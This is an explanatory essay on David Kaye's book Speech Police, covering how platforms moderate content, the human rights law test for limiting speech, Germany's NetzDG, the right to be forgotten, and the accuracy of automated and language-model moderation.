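# David Kaye's Speech Police: The Global Struggle to Govern the Internet

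## What is Speech Police, and what does it argue?

David Kaye's *Speech Police: The Global Struggle to Govern the Internet* is a 144-page book about who decides what people may say online. Columbia Global Reports published it in June 2019. It deals mainly with content moderation on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X), platforms that host users' posts and rank them for other users. Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts stay up, come down or reach fewer people. Kaye argues that these companies have come to govern public speech in much of the world, and that European attempts to restrain them have given them more power. He wants them to base their rules on international human rights law, the treaties and related standards that oblige states to protect rights.

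Kaye is a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Irvine, and was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from 2014 to 2020. A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to monitor and report on one area of human rights.

Much of the Rapporteur's daily work is writing to governments, and increasingly to companies, about particular restrictions on speech and attacks on journalists. He also writes two thematic reports a year, one for the Human Rights Council and one for the General Assembly, and visits countries to examine conditions there. Kaye went to Turkey, not long after the attempted coup of 2016, and to Mexico and Japan. The Rapporteur has no power to compel anybody, and he can make an official visit only if the government concerned invites him, so a government that wants to avoid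 scrutiny can decline to do so.

In a June 2019 talk, which the Carnegie Council published as *La police de la parole* (2019), Kaye recalled that some people were surprised the Human Rights Council chose an American because they expected zealotry about free speech. He said he overcame this by arguing only from human rights law and its case law in Europe, Africa and the Americas. That choice shapes the book, which starts from Article 19, although an American law professor writing about American companies might have started from the First Amendment.

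### The UN reports behind the book

Kaye had been writing reports on technology for the UN since 2015. The five that came before the book covered encryption and anonymity, the technology sector's effect on rights, the companies that provide internet access, content moderation, and artificial intelligence. The sixth, the *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur* of October 2019, covered online hate speech.

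The book draws most on Kaye's 2018 report on content moderation, *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. For the report, he visited the headquarters of Facebook, Google, Twitter, Reddit and GitHub, and spoke with staff at several other firms. He also asked for written comments and received them from 21 states and 29 other bodies, only one of which was a company. The report also drew on his letters to governments. He wrote to Germany about the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), its 2017 law requiring large platforms to remove illegal content or face fines. He also wrote to Kenya, whose election guidelines directed platforms to take down accounts spreading "undesirable political contents" within 24 hours.

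Kaye's main recommendation was that companies recognise human rights law as the authoritative global standard for expression on their platforms and revise their content rules accordingly. National laws differ between countries and suit a worldwide user base badly. The companies' own norms follow their business models, and Kaye thought them unstable and unpredictable. He also expected that companies applying human rights standards to themselves would be better placed to hold governments to them.

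Sixteen months after Kaye's report, Douek (2019) wrote in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* that the idea had been "fairly out of the mainstream" before the report, but that this had since changed.

In a companion report that followed in August 2018, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, Kaye (2018) examined how artificial intelligence affects the information people see. He looked at software that ranks and personalises content, software that finds and removes it, and the use of personal data for profiling and targeting. He worried most that people often cannot tell when an automated system has made a choice for them, which makes the choice hard to contest.

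### Article 19 and the three-part test

Everyone has "the right to freedom of opinion and expression" under Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948. People may hold whatever opinions they like, and they may look for, receive and pass on "information and ideas" in any medium and across borders. The right therefore protects readers as well as speakers.

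Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty. Its own Article 19 gives much the same guarantee, and 170 states had ratified the Covenant by the time of Kaye's platform report.

States may never interfere with the holding of an opinion. They may limit expression, but only if the limit passes a three-part test:

- **Legality.** The limit must be "provided by law". That means a public rule, adopted through regular procedures and precise enough to separate lawful speech from unlawful. Independent judges should generally oversee it.
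- **Legitimacy.** The limit must protect an interest on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The state must demonstrate that the limit protects that interest, or is likely to, and that it burdens expression as little as possible.

Suppose somebody hands out leaflets urging a crowd to burn down a shop, and the town council responds with a by-law banning all leaflets for a year. The by-law is public and clear, and protecting the shop serves public order. The ban still fails, because the town could have prosecuted the author and left everybody else's leaflets alone. If the mayor had privately asked local printers to stop printing leaflets, without passing a by-law, the restriction would have failed on legality before anyone considered whether it was needed.

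Article 20 of the Covenant, by contrast, requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" when this amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". A law that carries out this duty must still pass the three-part test. "Hate speech" is a looser term, and Kaye told his audience at the Carnegie Council that it has no defined meaning in law. Plenty of hateful speech falls short of incitement. Article 20 does not require states to ban such speech, so a state that wants to do so must justify the ban under Article 19.

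These obligations bind states, not companies such as Facebook, which cannot ratify the Covenant. Companies have separate responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Under these principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to rights violations, check its products and policies for such risks, consult the people affected, and offer a remedy when it does harm. Where local law conflicts with human rights, it should respect those rights as far as it can.

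Kaye concedes that the principles are not binding, but argues that the companies' enormous role in public life is reason enough to adopt them. That may persuade executives, but it gives a user whose post has been removed no basis for a lawsuit. Binding rules would have to come from governments, which the Covenant obliges to make sure that private firms do not interfere with free expression. Much of the book is about what goes wrong when governments try to regulate those firms.

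A test written for governments also needs some adapting before a company can use it. In Kaye's version, legality means that rules must be clear enough for users to predict what will get them into trouble. Necessity means that a platform must explain its choice of penalty, since it could also attach a warning, set an age limit or cut off advertising income. The closed list of legitimate aims is harder to adapt. Kaye wants companies to observe legitimacy too, but his 2018 discussion of company standards goes straight from legality and necessity to non-discrimination. The Covenant's list does not include keeping advertisers comfortable, and Kaye's discussion does not settle what a platform should do about lawful posts that drive them away.

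### Hossein Derakhshan and the centralised web

The book opens with the Iranian blogger Hossein Derakhshan, whose story Porchlight Books retells in its review, *Speech Police*. In 2008 he was so prolific and influential that the government in Tehran charged him with "spreading propaganda against the Islamic system", and he went to prison. When he came out in 2014, social media and what he called the Stream had largely replaced the web on which he had made his name. Instead of looking through separate websites, people opened Twitter or Facebook on their phones, where, in his words, "Algorithms have picked everything for you."

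Kaye argues that a web of linked blogs was hard to police. Readers followed links from one site to another without going through any single company. A censor who wanted to remove a piece of writing had to find each copy and deal with each host, perhaps in several countries. Once most people publish and read on a few large services, a government can take its demands to those companies, and a company can remove a post, or rank it so low that few people see it, with one decision.

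Kaye uses a claim from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar of the internet, that architecture regulates, meaning that the way people build a thing constrains behaviour much as a law does. For example, a speed bump slows cars whether or not a police officer is watching. Online, the architecture is software. A web of links and a ranked feed let people do different things even before any legislator or moderator has written a rule, and the feed's owner can change it.

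Pakistan shows how a government can use that point of control. It blocked YouTube for three years. According to Kaye's platform report, the ban compelled Google to set up a local version of the site that was susceptible to official demands to remove "offensive" material. The companies' commercial ambition adds to governments' leverage. Another review, Boing Boing's *Speech Police* (2019), points to the companies' wish for sales offices in every country, including those with terrible human rights records.

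A government may not need its own law to get a post removed. When a company removes a post as illegal, it generally does so only in the country that asked, but it generally removes posts worldwide if they break its terms of service, the contract between company and user. Officials can therefore get a post removed more widely by reporting it under the company's rules than by getting a court order.

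Derakhshan's story fits this argument imperfectly, because he was jailed in the age of blogs. The open web made his writing hard to suppress, but the state could still arrest him. China doesn't fit neatly either. The book recalls Bill Clinton's joke that controlling the internet there would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall, but the Chinese government later largely succeeded. Centralisation is better understood as making censorship easier and making it available to governments that cannot reach the author or would rather not be seen trying. It also gives the companies a power over speech that no blog host had, and the book devotes more space to this second effect.

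### What the book covers

*Speech Police* has seven chapters and a conclusion. After Derakhshan, Kaye turns to places where platform decisions did serious damage. In Syria, YouTube removed footage that human rights groups needed as evidence of war crimes. In Myanmar, Facebook largely failed to act while people used it to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. In Kashmir, Twitter deleted users' posts and suspended their accounts without explanation. Porchlight Books contrasts these cases with the European Union, where strong courts give individuals some way to challenge a technology company.

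Kaye also sat in on one of the meetings where Facebook staff debate the company's rules, and he reports on closed-door negotiations at the European Commission. He questions the platforms' growing reliance on automated moderation, meaning software that finds, ranks or removes posts that may break a rule. In discussing disinformation, he cites Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook does not want to be an arbiter of truth. Kaye replies that nobody asked it to be one, and that researchers want access to its data to measure the effects of false information. He ends with suggestions for companies and governments, and refers readers to his UN reports.

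Speech Police has a narrower scope than its subtitle suggests. "This is a book about the American platforms," Kaye said at the Carnegie Council, adding that he was most interested in the regulatory debates of the democratic world. The book covers Singapore and Kenya briefly. China's WeChat and Russia's VK, though large services, fall outside its main subject.

That leaves the book somewhat lopsided. Several of its gravest examples come from Syria, Myanmar and Kashmir, while most of its material on regulation comes from Europe, where courts are independent and people have other sources of news. In the same talk, Kaye said that an American can delete Facebook and go elsewhere, but that people in Myanmar or the Philippines rely on it for any independent information. He put the share of Facebook's users outside the United States at 85 per cent, and a remedy that depends on good courts and a well-meaning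 legislature will not help many of them.

### The thesis

Kaye begins with the power of the platform companies. In a passage quoted by Porchlight Books, he writes that the platforms "have become institutions of governance", with general rules and a bureaucracy to enforce them. He thinks people miss this when they argue over the old question of whether platforms are publishers or mere conduits. The platforms' decisions affect elections, public debate and access to information, and the billions of people who live under their rules have no say in writing them.

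Kaye thinks democratic governments have good reason to object, and he calls the European debate legitimate. But when a law requires a platform to find and remove illegal speech, and no court or public agency reviews the result, the platform decides what the law means. The largest firms can also afford to comply, while a start-up may not be able to. Attempts at regulation are therefore "paradoxically increasing corporate power".

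Kaye's remedy combines human rights law with public oversight. *A New Constitution for Content Moderation* (Kaye, 2019), an essay published the same month as the book, reduces the problem to who is in charge and calls for new forms of public oversight, supported by governments that protect rights. Companies would write human rights standards into their rules. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's summary of the book, governments would regulate how platforms make and enforce those rules and would stop demanding the removal of particular kinds of content. Kaye wants "individual and democratic rights at the center" of both efforts, as the Columbia Journalism Review quotes from the book. A company removing a post and a government asking for its removal would then have to justify themselves by the same standard.

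## How do platforms make and enforce rules for billions of posts?

Kaye means "institutions of governance" fairly literally, since a large platform has staff who write its rules, far more people who apply them, and a procedure for complaints. In his Carnegie Council talk, he said the earliest rules were what "some tech bros in Silicon Valley" would come up with, and that proper bureaucracies grew in the five to seven years before 2019.

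In a 2019 interview with the podcast WhoWhatWhy, Kaye called the argument over whether platforms are publishers or conduits "almost theological". A publisher chooses what it prints and is legally responsible for it, while a conduit, such as a telephone company, carries whatever its customers say. Facebook fits neither description because it lets nearly anybody post, then removes some posts and ranks the rest. Kaye pointed out that American and European law gave the companies immunity whether they left a post up or took it down, with exceptions such as child exploitation. Settling on a label would not give users an explanation for why their posts were removed or someone to ask about it.

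### From the policy meeting to the moderation queue

In 2018, Kaye sat in on a Facebook meeting that the company called a "mini-legislative forum". He told the Carnegie Council that it did resemble a legislature, though a rather young one. According to Porchlight Books, he was partly impressed because the staff generally asked the right questions and tried hard to answer them correctly. But he did not think this could hide "the legislative role they play for billions of users". Even conscientious staff can write a bad rule for a country they don't know, and the people who live there can't vote them out.

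Platforms publish their rules for users but give moderators fuller instructions. Facebook's instructions included photographs of the leaders of groups on the US State Department's terrorism list, according to a May 2019 report by Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues. They wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and Witness, which work on digital rights and human rights evidence.

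A post reaches a moderator when another user reports it, called flagging, or when software picks it out. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that some flagged posts go into an ordinary queue and others into a faster one for specialists. The moderator checks the post against the instructions and leaves it up or takes it down. People who keep breaking the rules face longer and longer bans. Moderators can escalate hard cases within the company, and users can appeal.

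In 2017 a prominent Emirati journalist posted a picture of Hassan Nasrallah, then leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, overlaid with a rainbow Pride flag. The joke mocked leftists who admired Hezbollah despite its lack of support for gay rights. Facebook took the picture down. Al Jaloud and colleagues explain that moderators were told to remove most images of the faces of known terrorist leaders, so whoever removed this one may have applied the rule correctly. An appeal to somebody with the same instructions might well have failed.

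Reviewers can see only a small part of what people post. In an essay adapted from the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Kaye cites YouTube's 2018 statement to Congress that users uploaded 450 hours of video a minute. At that rate, watching each day's 648,000 hours of video once would take 81,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

Platforms rely partly on users to find posts that break the rules and flag them. Kaye can hardly imagine platforms giving up flagging, because it gives people who are harassed a way to get help. But it is also easy to abuse. A group can agree to report the same person, and the platform may suspend her even though she has broken no rule. Kaye, who called this "a kind of mob rule", told WhoWhatWhy that governments can do it too, by faking a public outcry against their critics.

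### Syria, Myanmar and Kashmir

In 2011 YouTube blocked a video of the mutilated body of Hamza al-Khateeb, a 13-year-old whom the Syrian government had allegedly tortured and killed after separating him from his parents at a protest. Marchers in Syria were already carrying his portrait, according to The Nation's *YouTube Reinstates Blocked Video of Child Allegedly Tortured in Syria*. YouTube later restored the video.

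Removals accelerated in 2017, when Google began using software trained to find extremist videos. Footage of a killing can look much the same whether the killers posted it as a boast or a witness posted it as evidence. Al Jaloud and colleagues report that YouTube used automated flagging to terminate thousands of Syrian channels that documented abuses, including one belonging to the well-known Syrian Observatory for Human Rights. They count at least 206,077 videos of rights violations that became unavailable between 2011 and May 2019, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. Some of these videos disappeared before Google introduced the software, so it can't account for all of the losses.

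Courts use this kind of footage. When the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan Mahmoud al-Werfalli in 2017, it relied largely on social media videos and their transcripts as evidence of seven incidents. Appeals protect such material poorly because the person who uploaded it may be dead, in prison or without email.

Facebook's main failure in Myanmar was leaving up incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017, the army drove hundreds of thousands of them out of the country. According to Boing Boing, Kaye also describes Facebook suppressing warnings of genocidal violence, so the company apparently removed some posts it should have kept. Hiring people who read Burmese would not have been enough. Kaye told WhoWhatWhy that he doubted whether companies with a few language experts understood a country's politics, or their own effect on it.

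Facebook later improved its software for detecting hate speech in Burmese. Gorwa and colleagues report that removals prompted by automated flags then rose by 39 per cent in six months. Facebook could evidently have found more of this material earlier, although the figure doesn't measure how many of the extra removals were correct.

The pressure on Twitter over Kashmir came from the Indian government. India made 96 removal requests in the second half of 2016 and 104 in the first half of 2017, and Twitter acted on none of them. In the next six months India made 144 requests, and Twitter withheld 17 accounts and 32 tweets. Kaye gave these figures in a letter to Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, according to Scroll.in's *UN asks Twitter to explain why it is removing Kashmir-related posts*. He wrote that the reasons for the change were unclear. Kashmir Observer reported that the letter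 was dated 10 December 2018.

Withholding hides an account in one country, while suspension shuts it down everywhere. Kaye asked about both, but the counts cover only withholding. The press freedom group CPJ (2019) reported that the account of the magazine *Kashmir Narrator* was visible abroad, while users in India saw a notice. CPJ's tests in September and October 2019 found 93 accounts and another 29 tweets withheld in India, according to The Express Tribune's *India forcing Twitter to block tweets on IOK since August 2017*.

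Twitter also suspended users' accounts, and according to Porchlight Books, merely mentioning the political situation in Kashmir seemed to be enough. A moderator who knew the region could have distinguished a threat from a complaint about the authorities, but that would have made little difference if Twitter had decided to satisfy the Indian government. Without an explanation from the company, users could not tell whether moderators had misunderstood their posts or Twitter was acting to please the government.

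### How software finds a post

People often use "AI" for two different techniques. One is hash matching, which finds copies of material that somebody has already identified. A person first confirms that an image shows, say, child abuse. Software then converts the image into a hash, a short string of data that works like a fingerprint, and stores the hash in a database. It computes the hash of each newly uploaded image and compares it with the stored ones.

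A cryptographic hash of an image changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Moderation systems therefore generally use perceptual hashes, which are based on features such as shapes and corners and stay similar when someone crops the image or adds a watermark.

Facebook relied on matching after a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Gorwa and colleagues report that users tried to upload versions of the video at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of these uploads before they appeared, but some 300,000 got through.

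Kaye thinks automation has worked well for child abuse imagery because it is easy to identify and people broadly agree on what breaks the rule. A match is therefore more or less enough to show that an image breaks the rule. This isn't true of a still from an Islamic State video, which a news programme may be using in a report. By 2020, thirteen companies were using a shared database of terrorist material, so one company's mistaken entry could lead others to remove the same image.

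A classifier, by contrast, handles posts that nobody has reviewed. People label many examples as hateful or acceptable, for instance, and software finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups. The software then scores each new post on how likely it is to be hateful. The company sets the thresholds that determine what happens next. A post with a very high score may come down automatically, one with a middling score may go to a reviewer, and the rest stay up.

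The simplest text classifiers ignored grammar and word order, so they had trouble telling an insult from a complaint about one. Later classifiers took into account which words tend to appear together, but they still lacked much of the context. Kaye wrote in 2019 that machines had "a lot of difficulty with text", including its satire, irony and colloquial language. Irony reverses a sentence's literal meaning, and dialect causes errors when few training examples contain it.

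Classifiers can pick up bias from their training examples, the labels on those examples, or the rule the labellers follow. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, suggests that companies probably trained terrorism classifiers disproportionately on Arabic material, because they worked from American lists of terrorist groups that left out the far right. According to documents leaked from Facebook in 2020 and cited by Kayyali, who also co-wrote the 2019 report on Syria, the company's terrorism software "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". It is unclear what the 77 per cent is a share of, but the error was plainly large. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had translated many of its hate speech categories badly, automation took down only 0.2 per cent of the hate speech.

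### Upload filters and political speech

An upload filter uses matching or classification to screen posts before they appear. Kaye thought this a clear danger to political speech. Some people have usually seen a published post before a platform removes it, and they can object, but if a filter blocks the post first, only its author may know it existed. He also wanted to know who would write the code and choose what it looked for, since a filter could silence one political group but not its opponents. If a filter blocks a slogan on the morning of a march, winning an appeal three days later does little good.

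At UCLA in October 2019, Kaye compared such filters to prior restraint, the American legal term for stopping speech before publication. The European Union's top court had just ruled on a Facebook post calling an Austrian politician a traitor. As Kaye described the ruling, Facebook would have to block similar posts as well as exact copies. Software can find exact copies by matching, but to block similar posts it has to distinguish a repeated insult from, say, a news story about the case.

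The Christchurch video is a much easier case for a filter, because people had already identified it and few wanted it online. Kaye worried that the companies' confidence in their software encouraged European leaders to think it could filter out hate speech and disinformation too.

### Meta narrows its filters

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would use its automated filters mainly for illegal material and severe violations, and would wait for someone to report lesser ones. "The problem is that the filters make mistakes," he said, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Meta would also require more confidence before removing anything.

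Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 errors daily.

Raising a filter's removal threshold reduces wrongful removals but lets more rule-breaking posts through. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break a rule, and the filter removes 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches, is 60 per cent. With a higher threshold, it might remove only 40 posts, 38 of them correctly, which would raise precision to 95 per cent and lower recall to 38 per cent.

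Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The following quarter's update, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), put the reduction at more than 75 per cent.

Meta also removed less hateful conduct from Facebook and Instagram, taking down 3.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Part of the drop may be because Meta had relaxed its hate speech policy at the same time.

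More harmful material stayed up, though Meta's figures suggest the increase was small. Meta measures prevalence, roughly the share of views that are of content that breaks its rules. In early 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent and then rose again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

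The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found a much bigger change in comments to politicians. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the policy change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025, according to Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

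Both findings could be true, because comments to members of Congress are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, and Meta was judging hate speech by its new, looser rules. A before-and-after comparison also can't show how much threats would have risen anyway in a tense political year, but a fourfold rise is hard to dismiss. Meta now relies more on users to flag lesser violations, and those users may be the targets of the abuse or the people organising it.

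### What language models change

Kaye's account of the technology predates moderation by large language models. A company can now give such a model a written rule, a post and the conversation around it, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. Current models handle irony, slang and quotation far better than the classifiers of 2019 did, so this part of his argument is out of date.

Meta said in May 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. In December, its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that these models had beaten both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonation. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reported that Meta's newer systems also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Bloomberg's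 *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had since decided to use fewer outside moderators.

Overall precision has improved less. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta put it at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at about 91 and 92 per cent by the end of June 2026, which means roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was still wrong. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a software bug late in 2025 had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

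These precision figures are global averages, which can hide large differences between languages. If 95 per cent of removals were in languages where Meta was right 93 per cent of the time, and the rest were in languages where it was right 53 per cent, the average would still be 91 per cent. Kayyali warned in February 2025 that AI did worse in many languages that don't use the Latin alphabet or have little text to train on, and that language models could reproduce older biases. We can't tell from Meta's averages whether Arabic speakers now get the same accuracy as English speakers.

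Precision also measures how well Meta follows its own rules. A model that perfectly applied the old instruction about terrorist leaders' faces could still remove the Nasrallah picture. Somebody has to write the exceptions for satire and evidence of war crimes, and Kaye objected that the people affected have no part in writing them.

A more accurate model doesn't make the system any less secret, either. Users still need to know the rule and the reason their post was removed before they can argue with either. Meta offers some first-time offenders a short course in place of a penalty, and nearly half of those who answered its survey said they hadn't known the rule they broke. Meta has said that people will keep overseeing "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as appeals over disabled accounts, but it hasn't given the same assurance to users who dispute the removal of a single post.

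## Why does Kaye think European regulation made the companies stronger?

Germans who complained to Facebook in 2015 mostly wanted it to remove more content. Chancellor Angela Merkel had agreed to let in about a million refugees and other migrants, and the far right was using Facebook, and to some extent YouTube and Twitter, to incite hatred against them. Arsonists attacked refugee centres. In his Carnegie Council talk, Kaye recalled that Germans wrote to the justice minister, Heiko Maas, to ask why Facebook took down images of female nipples but left up incitement to hatred, which is a crime in Germany.

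### From a voluntary code to NetzDG

Maas complained to Facebook that it wasn't even enforcing its own rules on hate speech. He then called in Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft, which agreed to a voluntary code to take down hate speech that was illegal in Germany. The European Commission agreed on a similar code with the same companies in May 2016. The companies promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours, checking each post against their own rules first and against national law only where necessary.

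After about a year, Maas decided that Facebook in particular had broken its word, and he told his staff that they needed a law with penalties. The cabinet approved a bill in spring 2017 with the September elections in mind, according to *Internet Companies Can't Be Judges of Free Speech* (2017), a critique from the Berlin think tank GPPi. Parliament passed the bill that summer.

Kaye describes NetzDG loosely in talks. He told the Carnegie Council that it applied to companies above a certain income and carried fines of up to €50 million "per example". The law itself, the Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), is narrower. Its main duties applied to commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, and covered only posts that broke listed sections of the Criminal Code, such as those on incitement, insult and defamation.

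Once somebody complained, the network had 24 hours to remove a post that was "manifestly unlawful" and generally seven days to remove any other unlawful post. It could take longer than seven days if the decision depended on disputed facts, or it could refer the case to a recognised independent body and accept that body's decision. It had to explain its decision to the person who complained and the person who posted. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months.

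The text sets a maximum fine of €5 million but invokes a general rule that multiplies the maximum by ten for companies, so the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2017) put their maximum at €50 million. The listed offences concern the complaints system and the reports, so a single wrong decision about a post is not in itself an offence.

### Companies as judges

Kaye's main objection to NetzDG is that it made the platforms decide which posts broke German law. In July 2019 he gave the example of Holocaust denial, according to Index on Censorship's *Future of freedom of expression online* (2019). Germany bans it, but the law left Facebook to determine which posts counted, "outsourcing the decision" that a German court would otherwise make. Insult is harder to judge than Holocaust denial. A court can hear both sides and consider what provoked the remark, while a moderator has to decide by a deadline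 with only the complaint and the post.

NetzDG gave courts one role, which protected the companies. Before officials could fine a company for leaving up a post, a judge had to rule that the post was illegal (Library of Congress, 2017). The law gave no such hearing to someone whose lawful post was removed, and *Enforcement Through the Network*, a legal commentary on NetzDG, points out that platforms faced no consequences for removing too much. A moderator who thought a post was probably legal could still avoid any risk of a fine by deleting it.

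German users could still sue under their contract with the platform, and some did. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook had to tell users when it removed their posts and let them respond. Parliament amended NetzDG the same year to add a procedure for contesting removals. Kaye was right about the law as it stood in 2019, but the court and parliament fixed part of the problem within two years.

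GPPi made a different objection in 2017, that deleting posts does nothing to deter the people who write them. The murder of Walter Lübcke in June 2019 gave this objection some support. Lübcke, a local politician, had defended the open border policy at a town hall meeting in 2015, and right-wing forums circulated a video of his remarks for years, according to The Future of Free Speech, a think tank. The remarks were lawful, so the video gave nobody grounds for a complaint under NetzDG, whatever the people sharing it intended.

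### Who can afford to comply

NetzDG is a poor example of Kaye's other claim, that compliance costs protect the largest firms from start-ups, because its main duties didn't apply to networks with fewer than two million users. Those costs would have fallen on a mid-sized rival that had just passed the threshold.

Mike Masnick makes a broader version of the argument in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *digital services act* page, blaming Europe's own regulation for its dependence on American and Chinese platforms. His argument covers decades of economic rules, so it offers little evidence about content rules in particular. TikTok's growth in Europe under NetzDG also counts against the idea that these laws shut out newcomers, though TikTok had a rich Chinese parent company and a small European firm would not. This mechanism has much less evidence than Kaye's other one.

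### Google Spain and the right to be forgotten

Kaye's clearest example of a company becoming a judge concerns search results rather than hate speech. Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency that a Google search for his name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the sale of his property to pay debts. The agency ordered Google to remove the links, and Google went to court. In 2014 the European Union's top court ruled that people can ask a search engine to drop results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant. The newspaper's page stays online but no longer appears in searches for the name.

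Kaye likes that the case began with a citizen using democratic institutions to restrain a foreign corporation, which people in countries without independent courts can't do. He thinks the ruling favours privacy too heavily over expression, but he objects most to how the court put it into practice. In an interview about the book, he paraphrased the court as setting out the rules and telling Google to adjudicate. It could instead have had each member state set up a procedure for people to ask a court to order Google to remove a link.

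Like NetzDG, the arrangement favors removal. If Google refuses to remove a link, the person who asked can go to a regulator or a court, but readers generally never find out about the links it does remove.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, was one of the interviewers. He said the law applied to Google but affected him, since he might want to know whether his doctor had once been censured for bad surgery. He argued that because he was not European, a decision by European democracies had no more legitimacy for him than a decision by Google alone.

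Kaye agreed that European rules might affect Americans, who had no say in them, because a company often finds it easier to adopt one rule for everybody. But he saw nothing wrong in principle with Europe regulating, provided it chose better tools. He pointed out that Americans were also debating whether to break up Facebook without considering its users abroad, who were the large majority.

This is more a concession to Duffield than a rebuttal, but it helps explain why Kaye wants standards that no single country wrote. The court reduced the problem in September 2019 by ruling that EU law does not require Google to remove links worldwide.

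### Requests that never reach a court

Kaye told the Carnegie Council that when police forces want a post taken down, they "pick up the phone" and call the local Facebook or YouTube representative, or write to the same email address as any other user. They can rely on the company's terms of service, which ban much speech that the state could not lawfully ban.

Such a request avoids the three-part test, and the user learns at most that the post broke a company rule. By 2019 companies had begun to publish totals of government demands, but governments published almost nothing. Kaye said no one could know how often officials had made such requests to remove legal but inconvenient speech. He called the practice "itself a kind of government censorship", according to Index on Censorship, and he wants officials to go through the courts instead.

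### Disinformation and the spread of speech laws

A law against false statements needs somebody to decide what is false, and Kaye doubts that either governments or companies should do it. European politicians had reasons to distrust the companies with that job. Marietje Schaake, then a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said she was "not reassured" to have Mark Zuckerberg as a designer of people's truths. Kaye quoted her in a 2017 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Techdirt's *Europe's Ongoing Attack On Free Speech* quotes at length. The European Commission's 2018 code on disinformation partly avoided the question because it was voluntary and dealt mainly with political advertising, fake accounts and access for researchers.

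Singapore gave the job of policing false statements to its ministers. A May 2019 law lets any minister order the correction or removal of a statement that the minister considers false and against the public interest. The recipient must comply first and can then go to court. That year, Singapore's Media Literacy Council mistakenly gave satire as an example of fake news, according to *Truth Decay*, an article from the National University of Singapore.

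Kaye chose Singapore and Kenya for the book partly because Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, calls both "partly free". He argues that Europe's constant talk of the dangers of online speech has "given cover" to repressive governments, although he accepts that Singapore and Russia would have restricted speech anyway. Kenya's example supports the claim that Europe gave cover for restrictions rather than causing them. Kenya's election guidelines, which set a 24-hour deadline, date from mid-2017, before Germany's NetzDG took effect, so Kenya wasn't copying a system already in operation. But a government with such a rule could later point to Germany's.

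Other states did adopt the model. *Thoughts for the DSA*, a 2022 paper on the EU's plans, cites two reports by Justitia, a Danish think tank, which traced NetzDG's influence in more than twenty states, including Russia and Venezuela. France passed a law in May 2020 that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hate speech. Its Constitutional Council struck down the central provisions the next month because they limited expression disproportionately. Venezuelans had no comparable court. ARTICLE 19 had warned in 2017 that governments which use criminal law against critics would follow Germany's example.

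It is easier to show that the laws have similar wording than that one influenced another, and some of these governments were jailing critics long before 2017. The omissions in their laws are more telling. Chatham House, a London research institute, found that only one in five of the platform regulations it studied required companies to assess their effect on human rights.

### Did NetzDG cause too much removal?

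The companies' first reports under NetzDG, for the first half of 2018, show that they left up most of the posts people complained about. YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the posts reported under the law, Facebook about 21 per cent and Twitter about 11 per cent. But the companies could still have made many mistakes, and outsiders could not use the reports to check individual decisions.

Facebook's figures covered only about 1,700 posts, compared with more than 200,000 each for YouTube and Twitter. Its complaint form was hard to find, and the company checked posts against its own rules before it considered German law. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints. This was the best-known penalty under NetzDG, and it was for poor transparency, which Kaye also wanted regulators to address.

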